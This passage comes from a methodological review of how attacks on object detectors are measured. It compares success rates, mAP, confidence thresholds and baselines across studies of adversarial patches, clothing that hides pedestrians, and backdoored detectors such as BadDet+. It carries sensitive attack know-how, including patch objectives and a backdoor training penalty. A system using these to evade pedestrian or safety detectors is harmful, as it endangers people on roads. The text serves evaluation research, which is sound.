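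Their alternative, the Practical Attack Success Rate (PASR), requires that no reported box touches the person at all. For a person's box $g$ and the reported boxes $d$,

$$A(g) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \text{IoU}(g,d) = 0 \text{ for every } d \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

An image counts as a success if this holds for at least one person in it. Over the $T$ images in which the detector finds anyone before the attack, with $G_t$ the set of people in image $t$,

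$$\text{PASR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max_{g \in G_t} A(g)$$

PASR is stricter than ASR about each person but more lenient about each image. If an attack completely hides one person out of five in every image, ASR is 20% and PASR is 100%. If it leaves a small, badly fitting box on everyone, ASR is 100% and PASR is 0%. The gap between the two rates therefore doesn't measure how much ASR overstates an attack's success.

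Cao and colleagues also designed an attack, P3A, to do well on the new measure. It minimises the product of objectness, the probability of "person" and the IoU with the largest person in the image. They trained each patch on one detector with ordinary low-resolution photographs, then tested it on other detectors and other images, mostly from driving datasets. The table shows results on Faster R-CNN for patches trained on YOLOv2, averaged over eight sets of images. AdvTshirt is a pattern for clothing, and T-SEA is an earlier attack designed to work on detectors it was not trained on.

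| Patch | mAP (%) | ASR (%) | PASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 82.50 | 17.04 | 23.07 |
| AdvTshirt | 62.86 | 36.50 | 44.91 |
| T-SEA | 53.39 | 32.41 | 26.03 |
| P3A | 27.00 | 52.55 | 47.46 |

T-SEA is clearly stronger than AdvTshirt by mAP but barely better than random noise by PASR. P3A ranks first on all three measures, but it leads AdvTshirt by 36 points of mAP and less than 3 points of PASR. These results support the claim that an attack can cause a large drop in mAP while leaving few people completely undetected.

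The new measure, PASR, doesn't always rank its inventors' own attack, P3A, as stronger. On INRIA, a set of low-resolution photographs of people, P3A was stronger than T-SEA by both older measures when the patches were made with YOLOv5. It had a lower mAP (34.16% against 55.73%) and a higher ASR (48.61% against 40.60%). But its PASR was lower, at 21.65% against 28.41%.

PASR also has weaknesses. Random noise counts as a successful attack on 23% of images in the table, probably because missing one person is enough and driving scenes often contain small, distant pedestrians. In a crowd, a neighbour's box that overlaps a hidden person by one pixel makes the attack count as a failure, even though the detector still misses that person. The formula does not specify whether boxes with other labels count. If they do, an attack fails when the detector labels a person as a teddy bear. This is reasonable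 for a car that brakes for any obstacle, but not for an alarm that responds only to people.

Cao and colleagues justify counting an image as soon as one person disappears by pointing to safety rules for automatic emergency braking. They cite the American standard FMVSS No. 127 as requiring a 100% pass rate, though the wording they quote comes from the website of AB Dynamics, a supplier of vehicle-testing equipment. Such a rule tests whether the whole vehicle responds to a pedestrian, which supports judging attacks by outcomes. It does not show whether a box with an IoU of 0.1 would make the car stop.

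Their road test comes closer to that question. They filmed from a car moving at about 7 km/h towards a person with a patch printed on A4 paper, and measured the longest continuous period in which the detector found nobody. It was 2.30 seconds for P3A, long enough for the car to travel about 4.5 metres, compared with 0.40 seconds for the patch by Thys and colleagues and 0.30 seconds for T-SEA. A success rate would not distinguish scattered failures from consecutive ones, although thirty missed frames spread over a minute of video are much less dangerous than thirty in a row just before a collision. The test was simple, however, and Cao and colleagues acknowledge that they could not control all the conditions.

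### Low mAP without disappearance

mAP and ASR diverge even more clearly for backdoored detectors. In a backdoor attack, someone tampers with training so that the detector works normally unless an object carries a certain mark, the trigger. *BadDet+* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026) used a blue square as the trigger and tested whether marked objects disappeared. It compared its own attack with an earlier one, UBA, whose inventors had judged it by mAP on images with triggers. FCOS is a one-stage detector, and DINO is a descendant of DETR.

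| Detector | UBA, mAP | UBA, ASR (%) | BadDet+, mAP | BadDet+, ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 3.75 | 44.35 | 0.07 | 98.46 |
| FCOS | 4.89 | 28.65 | 0.26 | 96.95 |
| DINO | 0.19 | 97.88 | 0.86 | 97.59 |

Detectors with similarly low mAP can lose very different shares of objects. On Faster R-CNN, UBA reduced mAP to 3.75 on a scale of 0 to 100 but made fewer than half of the objects disappear. On DINO, a similarly low mAP came with the loss of nearly every object.

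Dunnett and colleagues found that detectors attacked with UBA often reported the same object several times or placed phantom boxes near it. They suspect this happens because UBA trains the detector on boxes with zero width and height. The extra boxes can greatly reduce AP even if the attack hides no objects. If an image contains one dog and nine false "dog" boxes score higher than the correct one, precision at the correct box is 1/10, so AP is 0.10 even though the detector still found the dog.

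The test images may explain part of the gap. To measure ASR, Dunnett and colleagues put the trigger on one object at a time, whereas in UBA's original mAP test, every object had one. Several triggers in one image could affect the detector more than a single trigger does. Even so, the comparison shows that researchers have to check each object to find out whether objects disappear.

### Separate success rates for separate aims

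A single success rate also may not show whether the detector still reports the true label. For mislabelling attacks, Dunnett and colleagues follow earlier work and count a success whenever the detector reports the chosen label on the object. The detector can still report the true label as well, as happened when Shapira and colleagues made a detector label cars as buses. Dunnett and colleagues therefore add a true detection rate (TDR), the share of attacked objects on which the detector still reports the true label. Successfully replacing the true label requires a high ASR and a low TDR. The table compares their attack with BadDet, an earlier backdoor attack, on COCO.

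| Detector | BadDet, ASR (%) | BadDet, TDR (%) | BadDet+, ASR (%) | BadDet+, TDR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 99.48 | 44.74 | 99.45 | 3.18 |
| FCOS | 99.45 | 75.94 | 99.28 | 2.78 |
| DINO | 99.26 | 58.34 | 97.27 | 1.54 |

Attack success rate alone makes the two attacks look equally effective. But the two BadDet rates for Faster R-CNN add up to 144%, so the detector must have reported both labels on at least 44% of the objects.

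The problem was worse on photographs of real traffic signs with the trigger attached. When Dunnett and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN with triggers in random positions, BadDet reached an ASR of 97.75% on these photographs with a TDR of 99.54%, so almost every sign kept its true label and gained a false one. BadDet+ lowered the TDR to 28.77%, still far above its result on COCO.

BadDet+ works by adding a penalty to the detector's training loss. For every predicted box that closely overlaps an object with a trigger, the penalty is

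$$-\log\big[1 - \sigma(z_c - h)\big]$$

where $z_c$ is the raw output for the true label and $h$ is a set limit. The penalty is close to zero when $z_c$ is well below the limit and grows steadily once $z_c$ is above it. Training therefore pushes the true label's score down whenever the trigger is present. The ordinary part of the loss then teaches the detector to report the chosen label instead, or nothing if the aim is suppression. Dunnett and colleagues thus use the correct-class output to build the attack and counts to judge it. The method assumes that the attacker controls the whole training process, which is more than BadDet needs.

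Their success rate for suppression counts an object as gone when the detector no longer reports its true label, even if it reports a wrong one instead. UBA's 97.88% on DINO could therefore include some mislabelled objects. To count only suppression, the condition would have to require that the detector reports no label at all for the object. *CIS-BA* (December 2025) and *DETOUR* (April 2026) also give separate success rates for mislabelling and disappearance.

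Winter and colleagues similarly use AP_loc to measure errors in the box's position and CSR to measure errors in its label, for attacks that alter the whole image. Separate measures make it possible to compare an attack that moves boxes with one that changes labels, which is not possible with a single mAP.

### What ALLUDE counts

Phute and colleagues found that the definition of success matters in their simulated street scenes. They prefer mAP to ASR because, they say, ASR assumes that the detector finds the object in every clean frame. That assumption fails under some of their weather conditions and camera movements. For one car filmed by a camera flying over it, AP was only 0.89 without any attack.

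The choice between AP and ASR matters less than it seems to. If each frame contains one object and the detector raises no false alarms, precision is always 1, and AP equals the share of frames in which the detector finds the object. AP is then exactly 1 minus ASR, and neither measure separates the effect of the attack from misses that would have happened without it. Both therefore need a clean value for comparison. In the flyover, an attacked AP of 0.80 would be a loss of 0.09 from the clean value, not 0.20.

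Phute and colleagues drew 100 of 5,400 possible combinations of object, weather, camera path, detector and attack algorithm. They scored 86 of them, excluding those in which the detector missed the object even without an attack. They call an attack successful if AP ends below 0.5, which happened in 40 of the 86 (46.5%). AP fell by at least 0.10 in 62 of the 86 (72.1%), so at least 22 attacks lowered AP by that much without counting as successes. For stop signs, AP fell by at least 0.10 in eight of ten cases, but only three counted as successes.

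The paper describes the 62 cases as attacks that reduced "detection confidence", but the AP values do not establish that confidence fell. AP could have fallen because of new false alarms, as in the example with the dogs. Confidence could also have fallen in the other 24 cases without changing the order of the detections or pushing any off the list.

Counts make it easy to compare many conditions at once. Attacks succeeded in 78% of cases with a fixed, raised camera but in only 20% with the flyover. In a regression on the yes-or-no results, the type of object and the camera path had significant effects, while the weather, the attack algorithm and the detector did not. But the regression had 26 predictor columns for 86 outcomes, and reducing AP to success or failure had already discarded information. Success rates ranged from 56% on Faster R-CNN to 38% on YOLOv11, but a sample this small could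 easily fail to confirm a difference of that size, and Phute and colleagues sensibly draw no conclusion from it.

### Near misses, ties and unexplained failures

The main objection to counting outcomes is that it misses partial effects that scores pick up. For example, the attacks on fire hydrants succeeded in none of ten cases, and AP fell noticeably in only one. The correct-class score could have stayed at 0.95 throughout or dropped to just above the threshold in every frame, and the count would be the same.

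Counts also produce ties at the other extreme. Phute and colleagues tested DETR on a simulated car with different textures. At night, AP was 1.00 for the car in its normal paint and 0.00 for all five other textures, one of which was random noise. The AP values therefore cannot show whether the optimised textures worked better than noise at night. Scores below the usual threshold, which Du and colleagues examined for their patched cars, might still separate the textures.

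A count also doesn't explain why an attack failed. Phute and colleagues offer two possible reasons why the attack rarely worked on the hydrants or the equally resistant pedestrians. Detectors may recognise these objects mainly by their outline, which a surface texture cannot change. The simulator also applies textures differently to different objects, so a weaker version of the pattern may have reached the detector. Either explanation would produce the same low success rate. Repeating the attack with a stronger pattern and recording the correct-class score could help to tell them apart. If the score fell steadily as the pattern got stronger, that would suggest the original was too weak. If it hardly changed, that would fit the outline explanation better.

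## Whether a lower score means a lost detection

At a confidence threshold of 0.5, a detector still reports a pedestrian whose score falls from 0.95 to 0.55, but it misses one whose score falls from 0.52 to 0.48, a drop one tenth as large. At a threshold of 0.6, the larger drop causes a lost detection and the smaller one does not, because the detector would not have reported a score of 0.52 even without the attack.

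An average score doesn't show which objects scored above the threshold. Wang and colleagues report an average of 0.62 for their retrained detector under the defence-aware patch. With that average, software with a threshold of 0.5 could detect every car or miss about three quarters of them.

Counting outcomes doesn't avoid the problem, because the count depends on a chosen threshold. Among recent studies of attacks on person detectors, *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) uses 0.5, *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026) uses 0.6, and *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) uses 0.7. *AdROD* (2026), which describes a defence for self-driving cars, uses 0.3. Both *AdROD* and the visible-thermal study cite earlier work for their choice, so at least two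 values have precedent. A person who scores 0.55 would count as detected at thresholds of 0.3 and 0.5 but as hidden at 0.6 and 0.7.

### The same patches at different thresholds

In *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026) measured how much the choice matters. They trained a separate patch for each of six detectors and pasted it digitally onto the person in each of 331 single-person photographs. The patch's sides were half as long as the shorter side of the person's box, so the head and limbs stayed visible. Their conditional success rate counts only images in which the detector still finds the person behind a plain grey square of the same size. YOLO-World and the two versions of Grounding DINO (GDINO) are open-vocabulary detectors, which accept labels as text. The table gives the success rate in per cent.

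| Threshold | YOLO11s | YOLO26s | RT-DETRv2 | YOLO-World | GDINO-Tiny | GDINO-Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 67.2 | 40.7 | 34.7 | 11.1 | 4.5 | 3.6 |
| 0.2 | – | – | – | 16.8 | 29.3 | 22.5 |
| 0.25 | 73.1 | 56.7 | 49.8 | – | – | – |
| 0.3 | – | – | – | 18.2 | 63.6 | 54.9 |
| 0.4 | – | – | – | 23.1 | 81.2 | 77.4 |
| 0.5 | 78.3 | 65.3 | 61.9 | – | – | – |
| 0.7 | 83.8 | 67.9 | 68.6 | – | – | – |

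At a confidence threshold of 0.1, GDINO-Base looks three times as robust as YOLO-World. At 0.2, YOLO-World is more robust, and at 0.4 the patch succeeds against GDINO-Base more than three times as often as against YOLO-World. Liang and colleagues used 0.3 for their main results, which they say is the conventional threshold for open-vocabulary detectors. At that threshold, YOLO-World is clearly the most robust of the six detectors.

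The differences between thresholds show where the scores ended up, provided the set of images was the same at each threshold. The patch left GDINO-Base with a best score between 0.1 and 0.4 on about 74% of images. For YOLO-World, 12% fell in that range and 77% stayed above it. The patch against GDINO-Base therefore weakened nearly every detection without removing many, while the patch against YOLO-World mostly failed but occasionally removed a detection completely.

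On a fixed set of images, a higher threshold can only delete boxes, so it can never turn a missed person into a detected one. The rise for every detector mostly follows from this arithmetic, and only its size is informative. Liang and colleagues instead read the rise as a sign that tasks which demand more precision are more vulnerable.

The threshold also affects the comparison of detectors with vision-language models, which give a box's position as text without a confidence score. The patch against one such model, InternVL3-2B, succeeded on 57.7% of images. That is a higher success rate than against two of the six detectors at their conventional thresholds, but higher than against five of the six if all the detectors run at 0.1.

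### An event camera at very low thresholds

An event camera records changes in brightness at each pixel instead of taking whole pictures at intervals. In *Adversarial Attacks on Event-Based Pedestrian Detectors*, Lin, Niu and colleagues (2025) designed clothing to hide people from a detector that uses such a camera. They covered a simulated person in black and white squares and optimised the pattern to lower the objectness and "pedestrian" scores. Then they printed the best pattern on paper, assembled it into clothes and recorded people wearing it.

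Alongside AP they report a sequence success rate, the share of short recordings in which the detector fails to find the pedestrian. These are the results for the finest pattern, with squares of 10 by 10 pixels:

| Threshold | AP, simulated | Sequence success, simulated | AP, worn indoors | Sequence success, worn indoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 11.8% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.01 | 15.9% | 1.4% | 0.0% | 2.1% |
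| 0.1 | 12.5% | 29.8% | 0.0% | 37.9% |
| 0.25 | 5.7% | 63.1% | 0.0% | 74.3% |

In the simulation, AP is about 12% at thresholds of both 0.001 and 0.1, while the success rate rises from almost nothing to nearly a third. The contrast is greater indoors, where AP is zero even though the detector found the pedestrian in every sequence at a threshold of 0.001. False alarms may have outranked the correct boxes. The sequence count may also accept boxes that fit too poorly for AP, since Lin and colleagues define the count only by whether the detector "successfully" finds the pedestrian.

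Neither measure is reliable across the whole range of thresholds. At 0.001, the sequence success rate is nearly the same for plain white clothing (0.0%) and the optimised pattern (0.2%), whereas AP differs widely (46.8% against 11.8%). A threshold that low keeps nearly every box the network proposes. This suits AP, which needs the full ranking, but it is a poor guide to what would happen in a car that has to ignore weak detections. The simulated AP values also rise between 0.001 and 0.01, although deleting the lowest-scoring boxes shouldn't raise AP under the standard definition, so something else in the evaluation may depend on the threshold.

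### When the threshold is part of the attack

A threshold can affect the attacked image as well as the count. The attack by Pham and colleagues changes pixels only inside boxes that the detector still reports, so it stops changing an object's pixels once the object's score drops below the threshold, unless another reported box overlaps the object. An attack run at 0.50 may therefore leave many scores only slightly below 0.50, and a detector set to 0.25 may still report those objects.

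This may be why the attack on their example image hid every object at a threshold of 0.50 but not at 0.25. That is one photograph, and they give no rates for the two thresholds over a whole dataset. They also compared thresholds more broadly and found that the attack had to distort images more at lower thresholds to reach a 97% success rate against YOLOv8 models. They measured distortion as 1 minus the correlation between the pixels of the original and altered images.

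Other results in the same paper use a threshold of 0.75, including the finding that 10% distortion is enough for a success rate above 80%. That threshold is easy for an attack that aims to make detections disappear, because the score only has to fall below 0.75. The attack would presumably need more distortion to reach the same success rate against a detector with a threshold of 0.25.

### Reporting the whole curve

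One compromise is to report the result at every threshold. *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2022) does this for clothes printed with a repeating pattern. Three people wore the clothes and turned slowly in front of a camera, indoors and outdoors, which gave 192 frames for each garment. The paper plots recall, the share of people the detector still found, against the threshold, so a lower curve means a stronger attack.

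This curve connects average scores with success rates. Take $s_c$ from boxes that fit the object well enough to count, and record 0 if there are none. With $R(\tau)$ as the share of attacked objects that the detector still finds at threshold $\tau$,

$$R(\tau) = \text{share of objects with } s_c \ge \tau, \qquad \text{ASR}(\tau) = 1 - R(\tau), \qquad \overline{s_c} = \int_0^1 R(\tau)\, d\tau$$

The average correct-class score is the area under the curve, because an object with a score of 0.3 counts as found at every threshold up to 0.3 and so adds 0.3 to the total before averaging. The average therefore gives every threshold equal weight, while a success rate uses the same curve at only one threshold.

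Hu and colleagues also averaged the success rate over nine thresholds, from 0.1 to 0.9, and called the result mASR. By the formula above, mASR is close to 1 minus the average score, and for any single object the two differ by at most 0.1. Against YOLOv2, they report an mASR of 0.893 for a dress, 0.771 for a T-shirt and 0.287 for a skirt, compared with 0.092 for clothing in random colours. The average scores must have been roughly 0.11, 0.23, 0.71 and 0.91 respectively. Averaging over thresholds avoids the arbitrary choice of a single threshold, but it gives mASR the same weakness as the average score.

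Suppose one attack leaves a person with a score of 0.45 in each of 90 frames, and another leaves a score of 0.05 in 50 frames and 0.95 in the other 40.

| Measure | 0.45 in every frame | 0.05 in 50 frames, 0.95 in 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Average $s_c$ | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| mASR | 56% | 56% |
| Success rate at 0.25 | 0% | 56% |
| Success rate at 0.5 | 100% | 56% |

The average and mASR can't distinguish these attacks, and a single success rate would rank them in opposite orders at thresholds of 0.25 and 0.5. Their curves are clearly different, since one stays at full recall until a threshold of 0.45 and then drops to zero, while the other is flat at 44% from 0.05 to 0.95. Where a curve is flat, the exact threshold hardly matters. If it drops steeply near the operating threshold, a small adjustment could undo the attack or complete it. Real detectors also vary in this way. In the physical tests in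 *UV-Attack* (Li, Liang and Xiao, 2025), success against Faster R-CNN, Mask R-CNN and Deformable DETR stayed fairly steady as the threshold changed, while success against RetinaNet, FCOS and YOLOv8 was sensitive to it.

A curve of $s_c$ alone still can't separate suppression from mislabelling. A second curve can be added to show the share of objects that the detector reports under any label, which are those for which the larger of $s_c$ and $s_w$ reaches the threshold. At any threshold, the gap between the two curves is the share of objects that the detector reports only under a wrong label. For a targeted attack, a curve of $s_t$ shows how often the detector would report the attacker's chosen label.

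In video, scores also have to be combined across frames, and an average can hide a detection in a single frame, which may be enough to raise an alarm. A person who scores 0.05 in nine frames out of ten and 0.90 in the tenth averages about 0.14, which looks like a successful attack. *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion* (2025) averages only the highest tenth of the scores in each video, which gives 0.90 in this example. It also reports the share of videos in which the highest score stays below 0.3 and no box overlaps the person with an IoU of 0.1 or more.

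### What would justify a single threshold

A system in use runs at some threshold, so if that threshold is known, the success rate there is the most relevant number. If it isn't, researchers often pick the threshold with the best F1 score, which balances precision and recall, on a set of validation images. But F1 scores may do little to narrow the choice. In *Automated Dislocation Detection in Electron Channelling Contrast Imaging* (2026), a study of crystal defects with no attack involved, the F1 score of a YOLOv8 model was almost flat for thresholds from about 0.05 to 0.7. Yet on the images the researchers wanted to analyse, lowering the threshold from 0.25 to 0.025 raised counting accuracy from 90.8% to 99.3%, and precision stayed at 96.8% or higher. Images with more objects that resemble defects might well give the opposite result.

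A stronger justification for a threshold starts from the harm each error would cause. Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, calculated that a car at 30 km/h needs about 22 metres for emergency braking. In their street images, a pedestrian at that distance is about 190 pixels tall. They classed clearly visible pedestrians at least that tall as foreground, and derived an upper bound on the threshold from those the detector would miss. They also counted the resulting "ghost detections", which are false alarms unrelated to any pedestrian. The bound varied between training runs of the same detector, so a value justified for one set of weights may not suit another. They also warn that measures averaged over many thresholds give too little weight to the range that matters for safety. This applies to mASR, which gives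 thresholds of 0.8 and 0.9 the same weight as 0.2 and 0.3.

Statistical calibration is another way to choose the confidence threshold. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025) uses it to keep a chosen type of error below a set rate. In its example, an error occurs when the detector keeps fewer boxes than there are real objects in the image. This is a weak requirement for safety, because a detector that missed all five people in an image would still meet it by keeping five false boxes.

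Such thresholds also depend on the images used to set them. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that tuning a threshold on familiar images does not guarantee a particular miss rate once conditions change. An adversarial patch is a deliberate change of conditions, so a low miss rate on clean images does not guarantee a low one on patched images. It can still be right to measure the attack at that threshold, since a real system's threshold would be fixed before the patch appeared. Researchers should likewise set the threshold on clean images, before they see which value favours the attack.

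For open-vocabulary detectors, the wording of the label has to be fixed too. *Does Your VFM Speak Plant?* (2026) reports that one object can score 0.78 under one text prompt and 0.15 under another, and prefers mAP for that reason. But a buyer could not use mAP to decide whether to trust GDINO-Base or YOLO-World against a patch. That decision depends on whether GDINO-Base can run at a threshold of 0.1, where the patch succeeded on only 3.6% of images, without reporting people who aren't there. The success rates count only missed people, so the buyer would also need a count of false alarms on clean images at the same threshold.

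## Which box is scored, and against what baseline

Suppose a detector runs on ten frames of an attacked car. It misses the car in seven and detects it with a confidence of 0.90 in the other three. The average confidence is 0.90 if the researcher averages only the reported boxes, and 0.27 if each missed detection counts as zero. Under a second attack, the confidence is 0.27 in all ten frames, so the average is also 0.27, but with a threshold of 0.25 the detector finds the car every time.

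An average over reported boxes can rise when an attack succeeds. Suppose the clean car scores 0.90 in three frames and 0.40 in seven, for an average of 0.55. An attack that pushes only the seven weaker scores below the threshold raises the average to 0.90. Counting missed detections as zero avoids this, but the network's real score is rarely zero. A car missed at a threshold of 0.25 scored somewhere between 0 and 0.25, so the true average here is between 0.27 and about 0.45. Du and colleagues narrowed this range by lowering the threshold almost to zero on patched images.

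Studies also average over different objects. Wang and colleagues include every real car in the test images, while the reduction rate that Woo and Lee use includes only cars that the detector found in the clean image. A car too blurred to detect even without an attack lowers the first average but is left out of the second.

Published averages can be as ambiguous as the invented ones. Mei, Lian and colleagues tested printed patches on 18 aircraft at 1:400 scale in *A Comprehensive Study on the Robustness of Image Classification and Object Detection* (2023), and recorded the average confidence of 20 detectors. They treated an aircraft that scored below 0.2 as unrecognised. Some of their averages are below 0.2, so these must include unrecognised aircraft, counted either as zeros or at their low scores. The SSD detector averaged 0.996 without a patch and 0.179 under a patch made against it. The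 lower average could come from sixteen aircraft at about 0.20 and two at zero, or from four at about 0.81 and fourteen at zero.

The 0.2 cut-off also makes the detectors look more robust than they would be in use. Mei and colleagues say the usual threshold is around 0.45, so their test counts an aircraft detected with a confidence of 0.30 as recognised, although ordinary software would discard it.

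### Boxes that belong to something else

The researcher also needs a rule for deciding which box belongs to the attacked object. Suppose two pedestrians have boxes 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, with centres 30 pixels apart horizontally, so the boxes have an IoU of 0.14. If an attack hides one pedestrian and the researcher accepts any "person" box with an IoU above 0.1, as Xie and colleagues did, the neighbour's score of, say, 0.95 is recorded as the hidden person's. Raising the limit to 0.5 prevents this error, but it records a zero when the detector still finds only part of the person, as with the upper-body boxes that Cao and colleagues describe. Allowing each box to match only one object prevents the error without raising the limit.

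NMS can also replace an object's box with its neighbour's. Suppose two pedestrians' boxes overlap with an IoU of 0.5, and the detector scores the attacked pedestrian 0.92 and the other 0.90. With an NMS limit of 0.45, NMS keeps only the first box. After an attack lowers the 0.92 to 0.85, it keeps the neighbour's box instead. If the researcher matches that box to the attacked pedestrian, which it fits at an IoU of 0.5, the score seems to fall by 0.02 instead of 0.07. If the researcher assigns it to the neighbour, the attacked pedestrian has no box and the score seems to fall by 0.92. Scores from before NMS would show the real change.

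The detector can draw a box around the patch itself. *DPatch* (2018), an early patch attack on detectors, reports that the YOLO grid cell containing the patch had a higher confidence than cells containing normal objects. A researcher who takes the highest score in the image may therefore be measuring the score of the patch's box.

*APRICOT* (2019), a collection of photographs of printed patches in real scenes, attributes a detection to a patch if its box has an IoU of at least 0.10 with the patch, is no more than twice the patch's size and scores above 0.30. The size limit excludes, for example, a correct box around a bench that the patch is sitting on. Confidence could not have separated the detections that met these rules from those that did not, because the two groups had similar distributions of confidence.

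Under some rules, an attack succeeds or fails on the whole image rather than on each object. In *DETOUR* (2026), an attack that aims to hide one class succeeds only if the detector misses every object of that class in the image. For example, an attack meant to hide dogs fails if the detector still finds one of the five dogs in a picture.

### Misses that the attack did not cause

In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017), Lu, Sibai and colleagues warned that researchers have to separate a detector's natural errors from the effect of an attack. They photographed stop signs from a car, and their YOLO detector found only 30% of them without an attack. They then cropped 100 of the signs, made adversarial versions, printed everything on A4 paper and photographed the prints from two distances. The table gives the share of prints the detector found for the clean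 signs and two of the three attacks.

| Printed sign | Found at 0.5 m | Found at 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 65% | 28% |
| Iterative attack | 29% | 27% |
| L-BFGS attack | 34% | 33% |

Under the iterative attack, the detector kept 45% of the detections it made on clean prints at 0.5 metres and 96% at 1.5 metres. The raw rates make the attack look equally strong at both distances because the detector missed most of the signs at 1.5 metres even without the attack.

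The L-BFGS attack seems to have helped the detector at 1.5 metres, where the detector found 33 altered signs but only 28 clean ones. Lu and colleagues also report a "destruction rate" (the share of attacks that stop working after printing) of 93%, which matches 26 of the 28 signs. If they calculated it that way, the detector missed two altered signs whose clean versions it had found, and found seven whose clean versions it had missed. Lu and colleagues recommend taking several pictures in the same setting, because natural errors are fairly random and an attack's effect is consistent.

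Their broader conclusion, that cars might have little to fear from such attacks, did not last. The stop signs by Chen and colleagues, optimised for many sizes and angles, worked in drive-by tests a year later. The warning about natural errors still applies, and some later measures build it in. *Robust Assessment of Real-World Adversarial Examples* (2019) subtracts the detection rate with the patch from the rate without it. With $f_{\varnothing,e}$ and $f_{P,e}$ as those two rates in condition $e$, such as a given distance or lighting, and $E$ as the set of conditions,

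$$\text{score}(P) = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in E}\big(f_{\varnothing,e} - f_{P,e}\big)$$

A patch scores 1 if the detector always finds the object without the patch and never finds it with the patch. If the detector finds the unpatched object in only 20% of frames, even a patch that always hides the object scores 0.2. According to the paper, a low score can therefore mean either a weak patch or a weak detector.

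*AdvScene* (2026) reports a similar quantity, "attack gain", next to the raw success rate, because a detector can miss an object in a difficult view even without a patch. It also reports results separately for each range of views instead of averaging over the scene, so views in which the object was hardly detectable without a patch don't dilute the results for the others.

### Covering part of the object

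A clean image is an incomplete baseline for a patch, because any patch hides what is behind it. In *Robust Assessment of Real-World Adversarial Examples*, a plain white patch scored 0.241. If an adversarial patch scored 0.60 on the same scale, about 0.36 of that would come from its pattern, assuming the effects of the pattern and of hiding part of the image add up.

*Breaking the Illusion* (2024) compares the average confidence of household-sized objects with and without a printed patch that overlaps them. Most of the patches measured about 7 by 7 centimetres, but the tennis racket's confidence dropped significantly only with a patch of 11 by 11 centimetres. The larger patch has room for a stronger pattern but also covers about two and a half times the area, and a comparison with the bare racket cannot separate the effect of the pattern from the effect of the extra coverage.

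Pavlitskaya, Hendl and colleagues (2022), in *Suppress with a Patch*, therefore replaced the clean image with one that carries a white patch of the same size in the same place. They wanted to remove every detection in an image, and did not require the patch to lie on an object. Their success rate over $N$ images is

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max\left(0,\; 1-\frac{n_i^{\text{adv}}}{n_i^{\text{white}}}\right)$$

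where $n_i^{\text{adv}}$ and $n_i^{\text{white}}$ are the numbers of objects that the detector reports in image $i$ with each patch. Other plain colours gave much the same results as white.

This control accounts well for the patch covering objects, but the formula counts boxes without checking what they contain. If the adversarial patch hides three real objects and causes three false alarms, the count stays the same and the attack scores zero. The maximum in the formula also makes harmless fluctuation look like success. Suppose each image has four detections with the white patch, and a useless patch adds one detection in half of the images and removes one in the other half. The additions count as 0 and the losses as 0.25, so the useless patch gets an average success rate of 12.5%.

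### Conditional attack success rate

Liang and colleagues matched each box to the person and compared each patched image with a control copy that had the plain grey square instead. Besides the six detectors, they tested five vision-language models of at most 4 billion parameters, small enough to run on devices such as robots. They trained the patches on 1,324 photographs with full access to each model, applying random rotations and brightness changes.

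Let $G$ be the set of images in which the model still finds the person behind the grey square, with an IoU of at least 0.5. Let $f_i$ be 1 if the model no longer has such a box when the adversarial patch replaces the grey square, and 0 otherwise. The conditional attack success rate is

$$\text{cASR} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{i \in G} f_i$$

Suppose the grey square alone makes a model miss 40 people out of 100. An adversarial patch whose pattern has no effect would then have a raw success rate of 40%, which is too high. If we subtract the grey result, a patch that hides all 100 people would score only 60 points, which is too low. The conditional rate, which counts only the 60 people the model still detects with the grey square, is 0% for the first patch and 100% for the second.

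According to Liang and colleagues, the grey square mostly affects models that predict tight boxes, because covering the middle of a person shifts such a box enough to fail the overlap test. A raw success rate would therefore penalise the most precise models.

Conditional success rates ranged from 9.2% to 57.7% on the vision-language models and from 18.2% to 78.3% on the detectors. Because these ranges overlap, replacing a detector with a vision-language model doesn't reliably protect against patches. The patches were digital, so printed ones may perform differently.

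A drawback of conditioning is that each model is graded on a different set of images. On 999 street photographs from Waymo, a self-driving company, the control set for InternVL3-2B contained only 305 images, and those were the ones it found easiest. Without any patch, it found the person in 27.6% of the photographs, or about 276. The grey square must therefore have helped it find the person in some photographs, so even a plain square is not neutral for every model.

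Conditional rates also count natural fluctuation as success. The same kind of calculation would give the L-BFGS attack at 1.5 metres a success rate of 7% (two of 28 signs lost), even though the detector found more signs with the attack than without it. Researchers could estimate this error by testing a second harmless patch, perhaps in another colour, on the same control set.

### A confident box in the wrong place

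Liang and colleagues divide the failures into three kinds. In an omission, the model outputs no box. In a substitution, it outputs a box that overlaps the patch with an IoU of at least 0.5. In a displacement, it outputs a box that matches neither the person nor the patch. The shares of the three kinds add up to the conditional success rate, apart from rounding. The table gives these shares as percentages for four of the models, first on the validation photographs and then on the Waymo ones.

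| Model and images | cASR | Omission | Substitution | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s, validation | 78.3 | 72.8 | 0.0 | 5.5 |
| YOLO11s, Waymo | 86.1 | 81.5 | 0.0 | 4.6 |
| GDINO-Base, validation | 54.9 | 29.9 | 10.7 | 14.3 |
| GDINO-Base, Waymo | 40.2 | 1.4 | 18.0 | 20.9 |
| InternVL3-2B, validation | 57.7 | 56.7 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| InternVL3-2B, Waymo | 35.4 | 4.6 | 1.3 | 29.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, validation | 20.1 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 18.7 |
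| Qwen3-VL-2B, Waymo | 39.7 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 38.8 |

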